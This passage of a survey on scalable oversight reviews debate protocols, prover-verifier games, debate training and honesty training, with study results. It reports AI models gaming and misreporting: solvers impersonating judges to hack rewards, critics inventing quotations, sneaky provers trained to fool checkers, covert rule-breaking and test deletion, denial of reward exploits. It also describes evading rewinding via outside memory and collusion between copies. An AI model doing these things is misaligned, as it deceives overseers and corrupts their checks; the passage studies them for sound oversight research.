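The 2018 theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed this requirement in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power. One model produces its whole chain of reasoning, the other points to a faulty step, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the problem grows. For a contract, the person would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. They also wrote a machine-checked version of one of their main theorems in Lean.

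The protocol requires debaters to write out reasoning that a careful person could check from start to finish. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible. A model may need only a short computation to reach an answer, while the version a person could follow is too long for the model to write. Recursive debate avoids writing everything out by exploring only one path through the argument, but it lets a dishonest debater choose how to split the claim.

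Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that people debating physics problems had found a way to exploit this. They built obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate with reasonable effort. A simplified example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none between X and its square root. The honest debater knows that one part is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

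A judge could learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be hard. Judges had no such clue in the physics arguments. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and nobody knows which. A check of a random step passes with probability 0.999, compared with 1 for a sound argument, so a pass favours soundness by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001. The opponent can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

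### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a reply to this problem that gives the two models different jobs:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

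The prover must now find a flaw, and the estimator wins if neither model can find one. In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each half of the claim a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest prover can't successfully attack either figure unless it can determine which side of X the factor lies on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the prover obfuscates. The estimator needs only about as much computation as the prover. The proof constructs an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, so the prover cannot reliably pick out a wrong probability.

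An honest prover can also win against any estimator if it can find a stable way to split its claim, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true claim by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. For example, if a claim needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, reducing each probability from 100% to 99% gives the prover no large error to attack, but lowers the chance that all 100 are true to 37% if they are independent. If the claim needed only a majority of the subclaims to be true, the same reductions would give it at most a 2% chance of being false, however the subclaims were related.

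The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can find only unstable ways to split it, because the protocol cannot distinguish such a claim from a false one argued in the same way. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but does not cause it to accept false claims. It is still unknown how many important claims have stable arguments.

The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version defines stability using the overall probability of each subclaim. UK AISI lists further gaps in the theory. Unlike an opponent in ordinary debate, the estimator cannot offer counterarguments, and the proof for honest provers assumes that they estimate probabilities accurately enough to know which subclaim to contest. *An alignment safety case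 sketch based on debate* (2025), discussed in a later section, relies on both stability and sufficiently reliable human input.

### Spot checks with a single prover

Chen and colleagues do without a second model by restricting the kind of claim. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For such computations, one of their protocols runs as follows:

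1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot change the record later.
3. It proves, by a method that needs no oracle, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks random entries, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

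If the claimed output is wrong, more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because the computation tolerates errors in up to that share. The chance that q random checks all miss the errors is therefore at most (1 − ε)^q. With ε = 10%, 29 checks reduce this chance below 5%, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047. This number of checks is enough whether the record contains a thousand answers or a billion. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 299 checks to get below 5%.

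The cryptographic steps add a very small chance of error, and they are secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it takes more rounds and more work from the verifier. A third protocol of theirs needs only one question and no robustness. It requires an oracle with enough algebraic structure, such as a specially encoded database, and human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

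The main question is therefore how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues consider the robustness assumption natural because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This doesn't work for one of their own examples, a long contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose one clause in 1,000 is bad. If one lawyer judges each clause, a dishonest prover has to falsify one answer in 1,000. If nine lawyers judge each clause, it has to falsify five answers in 9,000, an even smaller share. The verifier would then need thousands of random checks to have a good chance of finding a false answer, whereas asking one lawyer about every clause would take only 1,000 questions. The protocol is better suited to conclusions that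 depend on the balance of many judgements, such as whether most reviewers would find an answer helpful.

Even for a robust task, the protocol establishes only what the oracle's answers imply. If all the lawyers share a misconception, the spot checks will confirm it. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, so the protocol does not cover tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments and leave it to future work to determine which realistic oversight tasks meet their assumption.

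### Rewinding the model

A verifier that controls the computer running a model can save the model's state and restore it later. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. The verifier asks about one entry in the prover's record, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The restored model has no trace of the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its new answer to fit the earlier one, just as if it had fixed its whole record in advance. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage now that AI is bringing closer scrutiny to the unproven assumptions behind it.

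For a robust computation, an honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a cheating prover, however powerful, succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol 26 times reduces that probability to below one in a trillion. The verifier must do a preparation step once for each computation. After that, the verifier's running time depends on the length of the input and output and on ε, and hardly at all on the size of the computation.

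The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not rewind. For example, a model could record earlier questions in a file outside the saved state. A verifier can prevent this when the model runs alone on its own machine, but it would be much harder for an agent with internet access, because other computers keep records that the verifier cannot erase.

Guan and colleagues adapted an experiment from the 2018 debate paper, which used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In the original, two agents saw an image that the judge could not see. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. After four or six pixels, the judge, a small neural network, chose between the two claims. The new experiment had no debaters, and its oracle was a network of the same design as the original judge. From six random pixels, the oracle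 identified the correct digit 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of the answers were a given digit.

| Oracle answers in the full computation | Oracle questions from the verifier | Verifier's time compared with direct computation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (2^8) | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 (2^16) | 76 | 46 times as long |
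| 4.2 million (2^22) | 76 | 1.17 times as long |
| 67 million (2^26) | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The figures are medians over about 50 images, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion. The number of questions stays almost constant because the typical robustness stays at about 0.31. At that robustness, 76 questions are enough, since 0.69^76 is less than one in a trillion. The protocol looks slow in these timings because the team had computed the network's answers in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. If a person had to give each answer, the number of questions would matter much more.

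The reported runs used honest provers, so the experiment measures how much work checking takes, and only the proof supports the claim that the protocol protects against cheating. Guan and colleagues also chose images on which the vote was clear. They acknowledge that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is needed for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and nobody has yet tested it on such a computation.

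Sometimes the evidence behind an answer is confidential, such as an employee's medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that neither single-prover protocols nor debate can in general check such answers without exposing that evidence, unless the oracle signs its answers cryptographically.

### How often judges pick the right side

The theorems assume that the judge is reliable. Researchers have measured that reliability in simpler debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange, with mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.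 When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently improve on the judge's own answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments that collected 507 human judgements. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three rounds. The copies wrote at the same time because the team's earlier study had found that speaking second is an advantage. Each person chose between the statements before and after reading one debate. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

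| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

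A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Debate clearly helped people, but those who had read a debate were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If they were equally accurate whichever statement was true, a verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or about 1.4. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value of 1.0 does not support this.

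The comparison with a single adviser is less informative than it looks, because the adviser defended the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the rest. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time, so a persuasive adviser could hardly have improved judges' average accuracy.

When language models served as judges, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Panels of models did not do significantly better, whatever their size. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered members that were right abandoned their answer more often than those that were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

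*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a different form of debate. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge heard only the proposer defending its solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, so the researchers could check every verdict. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

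| Task | Strong model | Judge | Solved by the strong model alone | Solved by the judge alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
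| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still statistically significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

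Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in every pair that benefited and in none of the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the pairs that did not benefit, the judge did much less checking after reading the critic's response, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. The gap between the two models' ability to solve problems does not explain which pairs benefited, since the programming pair with the largest gap gained nothing. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions because they always occurred together, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

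### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the judge can see. When only the debaters can read the text, their quotations give the judge new evidence. Debate has a harder task when the judge already has everything, as in the programming problems, because it has to help the judge find an error it missed. This would explain why debate did better with hidden texts than in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

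How much the judge already knows also matters. The human participants in the 2026 study knew little about the topics and had a lot to learn from Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve, and a persuasive argument for the false statement could lower their accuracy further. But although the two models started at almost the same accuracy, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. If that fall is real, prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, and the judges may also differ in how carefully they check what they read.

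The experiments also differ in whether anyone has to defend a falsehood. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to, and the single adviser had to in half of the sessions. In the programming and logic tasks, the proposer always defended its own answer, and the critic could agree with a correct solution. This makes the comparison with a single adviser fairer. It also lets the judge learn from the critic's agreement, which is impossible when an opponent must always object.

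No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time with the same judges and tasks. All the models in the two 2026 studies were prompted to debate but had not been trained to win debates. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might argue more clearly, or it might learn which mistakes its judge tends to make.

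## Training models so that their answers can be checked

Self-Proving Models learn to satisfy a hand-written verifier, but few language model tasks have one. For other tasks, researchers can train a verifier or use an existing model as the judge, and then train a prover against it. Zhang and colleagues observe that machine learning has mostly used prover-verifier games in this way, to train models to produce outputs that a weaker checker can check more easily. This training risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing the task better.

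### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two neural networks together on yes-or-no questions. Training rewards one network, the verifier, for answering correctly, and the other, the prover, whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

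In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image contained a blue plus sign, but it could process only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. If there was no blue plus, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

What the networks learn depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover goes first, and half of the images contain a blue plus. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover always sends useful locations, a good verifier will give yes a probability of 99% for half of the images and 1% for the rest, and the average penalty is about 2.3. If the prover sends the same message for every image, the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of 50% each time, and the penalty falls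 to 0.69. The prover therefore does best by giving no information, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

The game works if the verifier commits to its rule first, before it sees the question. Anil and colleagues prove that the players are then in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound. The proof assumes that the verifier can learn such a rule. A verifier with a worse rule could gain by switching to a complete and sound one, because the prover would then respond with valid proofs.

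In their simulations, however, both networks chose their strategies at the same time, which is easier to compute. That version also has bad equilibria, such as one in which the verifier ignores the prover. To test what the verifier had learned, the team froze it and used an optimiser to search for messages that would make it wrongly answer yes. On the image task, 99% of its yes answers were still correct. The same search always fooled a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the more robust verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

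### When an equilibrium amounts to a proof system

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this theorem depends on the prover sending only one message, and always sending the same message for the same question. Under looser conditions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

Hammond and Adam-Day's version of the game allows several rounds of questions and measures worst-case errors instead of average ones. Let *a* be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any true claim, and *b* its highest probability of accepting any false one. The verifier tries to minimise *a* + *b*, and the prover tries to minimise *a* − *b*. A proof system counts as valid if *a* + *b* is below 1, the total for a verifier that accepts everything. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a problem has any valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly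 when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

Ordinary training does not implement this game, because it minimises the average error on a sample. If a verifier always accepts one particular false claim and judges a thousand others correctly, its average error is about 0.1%, but *b* is 1. The sample may not even contain the worst question, and training may settle in an equilibrium that is stable only against small changes. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third network that searches for the hardest questions, but did not use one in their experiments.

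In Hammond and Adam-Day's main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a short program matched its description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Part of this gap came from a flaw in the lone verifier's training, since its accuracy rose sharply when they adjusted the procedure. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that it trains powerful models to mislead weaker ones.

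### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the idea to large language models and tested whether it helped people. Working at OpenAI, they used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two steps:

1. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds. Each time, they started again from the same pretrained model.
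2. They trained a large prover, which received one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for convincing solutions that were incorrect.

For comparison, the team also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors were slower and less accurate on the solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. On the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, and ended about as fast and accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions.

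The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

The game also depended on verifier size, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

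The sneaky prover also became better at fooling people. In a pilot study, contractors caught fewer of its errors in later rounds. The pilot also tested a prover that had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. Repeated rounds with this prover made the verifier harder to fool, but the contractors' judgements did not significantly improve. Both results are weak evidence, because the pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become practised or tired.

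### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write it up, which might remove the tax. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work as an explanation that a small verifier can check. As in the earlier game, the translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky one must argue for a wrong answer. The translator's objective is to maximise

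½ E[r(v, F) + r(v′, 1 − C)]

Here E is the average over problems, and v and v′ are the verifier's scores for the faithful and sneaky explanations. F is 1 if the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, and C is 1 if the sneaky translator's answer is correct; each is 0 otherwise. The function r gives any explanation that fits its role a higher reward than any that does not. Among explanations that fit, it gives more to those with higher scores.

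Kim and Lee prove that the players are in equilibrium, with the verifier leading, exactly when three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's explanation whenever that answer is correct, and the verifier rejects every explanation of a wrong answer. The solver can still be wrong, and a sound verifier then rejects the faithful translator's explanation.

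They tested the method with Llama-2-7b as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is less impressive given that its prompt contained that answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee mention that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof.

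Whether the tax has gone depends on how easy the explanations are to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. One of their sample problems gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same working and answers 126. A hurried reader could easily prefer the wrong explanation, because its answer matches its last line of working.

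### Training with a critic at Google DeepMind

In these games, the trainers knew the correct answers and used them in the rewards. Debate could provide a training signal when nobody knows the answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, 2024) had already found that a judge was more accurate after the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. For each question about a text, the debaters argued over two given answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

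Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model produce its own answer. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts serve as the reward. The team used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each attempt ran as follows:

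1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as solver, wrote a solution.
2. The same model, acting as critic, wrote a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged eight times whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward *r* was the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

Training updated the model in both roles but never changed the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. In the baseline, the judge read the solution with no critique. A third version used the true answers as the reward, to show how much better training could work with a perfect judge.

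| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. This estimate is rough because the true-answer version had only one training run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

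After the solver's accuracy peaked in the baseline, it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, declined steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, developers could not see the peak and would not know when to stop training, so this stability would matter more to them than the extra two points.

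The baseline solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to impersonate them, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

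The critic also found ways to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team got its results by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even then, the critic used capital letters and claimed "catastrophic" flaws. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections, and late in training it rarely conceded.

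Two further experiments suggest that much depends on the judge. In the first, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of this weakness. In the second, the critic trained with true answers on solutions from a frozen solver. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

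### Why another team's critics fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The solver's accuracy rose in their runs too, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already solve and judge accurately before training, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The easier problems could explain the result, because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report and can raise its reward only by making false objections.

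It cannot be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also fooled the judge, on hard problems and with capable models, whenever its critiques had no length limit. The word limit therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, and the strength of the judge for some of it. A proper test would use the same models and vary problem difficulty and critique length separately, which neither team has done.

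The comparison also shows that an inaccurate judge can still train a good solver. Suppose a judge has been pressured into rejecting most solutions, and accepts only 20% of correct ones and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average, so training favours correct answers. Training goes wrong when wrong solutions receive as much reward as correct ones, which can happen if the solver learns to impersonate the judge.

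Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than the baseline. But they also cite experiments that imitated training by picking the best of many attempts, and optimising the critic added little in those experiments. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the prover-estimator protocol from the previous section, using long-context reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

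### Whether an explanation trained to persuade is evidence

These experiments show that training can make errors easier to catch, or a judge harder to exploit, on the tasks and with the judges tested. They do not establish worst-case soundness, because the checker is itself a trained network and nobody has a bound on how often it accepts new false arguments. Some work uses "soundness" for something weaker. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) applies a prover-verifier game to image classification and defines soundness as how often, averaged over images, the verifier avoids a wrong label when one trained adversary tries to mislead it. A different adversary might succeed more often. The paper also gives a theoretical bound on how informative the prover's evidence is, but the bound relies on two assumptions about quantities that nobody can in general estimate from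 data.

Training a prover to persuade a checker can make the prover's explanations worthless. The invented numbers below illustrate how training can change the likelihood ratio of the checker's acceptance.

| Stage | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| After training the prover to persuade | 98% | 70% | 1.4 |
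| After retraining the checker on the prover's best wrong answers | 90% | 9% | 10 |

In the second row, the explanations are more convincing than before but provide much less evidence. The sneaky prover is meant to produce the result in the third row by supplying the wrong answers that the checker most needs to learn from. The 9% holds only until someone trains a better sneaky prover, so a fair test freezes the checker and trains new attackers against it. Kirchner and colleagues did this with three kinds of attack. After the first round, checkers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three for 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. Such results are useful because they show how much effort a successful attack takes, but they do not put an upper limit on the soundness error.

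In DeepMind's scheme, users of the trained model would not see a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, which may lie during training if that makes the solver more reliable. The evidence for any one answer is then how well the training method performs on average, and so far the method has worked on competition mathematics. The method also assumes that the solver and the critic are both trying to win, but two copies of an already misaligned model could collude to fool the judge.

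Training a model to persuade its checker does no harm when the checker is sound. A model trained to satisfy Lean's proof checker, for example, can succeed only by writing a valid proof. A trained judge also rewards confident language and false quotations, so its approval is weaker evidence. A reader can check the steps instead of relying on that approval, as the judges did in the pairs of models that benefited from a critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Anyone can add 42 and 126 to confirm that the library lent 168 books, even though the translator left that step out.

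## Training models to behave safely and to report on themselves

Developers also train models to follow safety rules, to admit misconduct, or to lack dangerous knowledge, and then cite the training as a reason to trust them. Training alone is a weak reason, because models with different tendencies can earn the same reward. A model that deceives people only when nobody can check does as well in training as one that never deceives anyone. Because the training record shows only what the developer rewarded, finding out what the model learned requires tests, preferably on cases that look nothing like the training.

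### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran such tests in 2025. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues describe them in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Their training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts:

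1. The researchers write the principles, which here included a ban on covert actions and strategic deception.
2. A model receives the principles along with a set of tasks, and writes out reasoning that applies them.
3. The researchers keep the good examples and train the model on them with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall them unaided.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, a grader that can see the principles rewards answers that follow them.

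The team then ran 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training tasks and included more than 180 settings. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and in 0.4% after it. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The evaluations were also designed to elicit covert actions, so the 0.4% is not an estimate for ordinary use, where the rate could be lower or higher.

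### Rewarding a confession separately

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that a model will sometimes misbehave, and tries to make it say so. The OpenAI team trained GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer.
2. A further message asks for a confession, a full account of whether the model kept to the letter and spirit of its instructions.
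3. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to confess. It cannot raise or lower the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests, and does so by deleting the test that fails. If the grader misses this, the answer earns full reward. If a single reward covered both the answer and the model's report of what it did, admitting the deletion would lose the model that reward, so training would teach it not to admit it. Rewarding the report separately lets the model keep the reward for its answer and earn a second one by admitting the deletion.

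The model often confessed when it had misbehaved, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misconduct left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

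The scheme works only while confessing is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. If the judge cannot tell whether the model deleted a test, a plausible denial gets the same reward as the truth, and training may teach the model to deny it.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) go further and separate the weights as well as the rewards. Their reviewer is a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers, so training it cannot change the model's ordinary behaviour. Once the model has answered, they switch the reviewer on and ask for a review that ends in a pass or a fail. To produce training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that invited misconduct. It then wrote reviews knowing which instructions had produced each answer, which someone reading only the answer would not know.

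The main experiment used a version of Llama that researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as higher scores for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny exploiting them.

| Reviewer | Bad answers failed | Clean answers passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| An ordinary Llama, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 1.8 |
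| The same model, with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% | 28 |

A ratio of 28 is strong evidence, but only about this planted fault, and it comes from the best of several versions. The quirks were also easier to detect than the paper claims, since an ordinary Llama model caught nearly half of the bad answers from the text alone. But in its written reports, the reviewer often named the quirks, and in many cases it also named a fictional Oxford study that it could hardly have inferred from the answers.

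The method did badly on fabricated statistics unless the training covered them specifically. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without registering it as false, whereas when it flatters or cheats, it knowingly acts against the user's interests. If so, honesty training will not make the model confess to inventing the number, because it does not recognize that it did anything wrong. The reviewer can also be attacked. In tests on two other models, an automated attacker targeting the reviewer got its first false pass after about four attempts. Adding one sentence to the reviewer's instructions stopped the attacks on one model for at least 50 attempts but made no difference to the other.

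### Removing dangerous knowledge

If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning how to do something dangerous, its good behaviour on that subject does not depend on its motives or on whether it suspects it is being tested.

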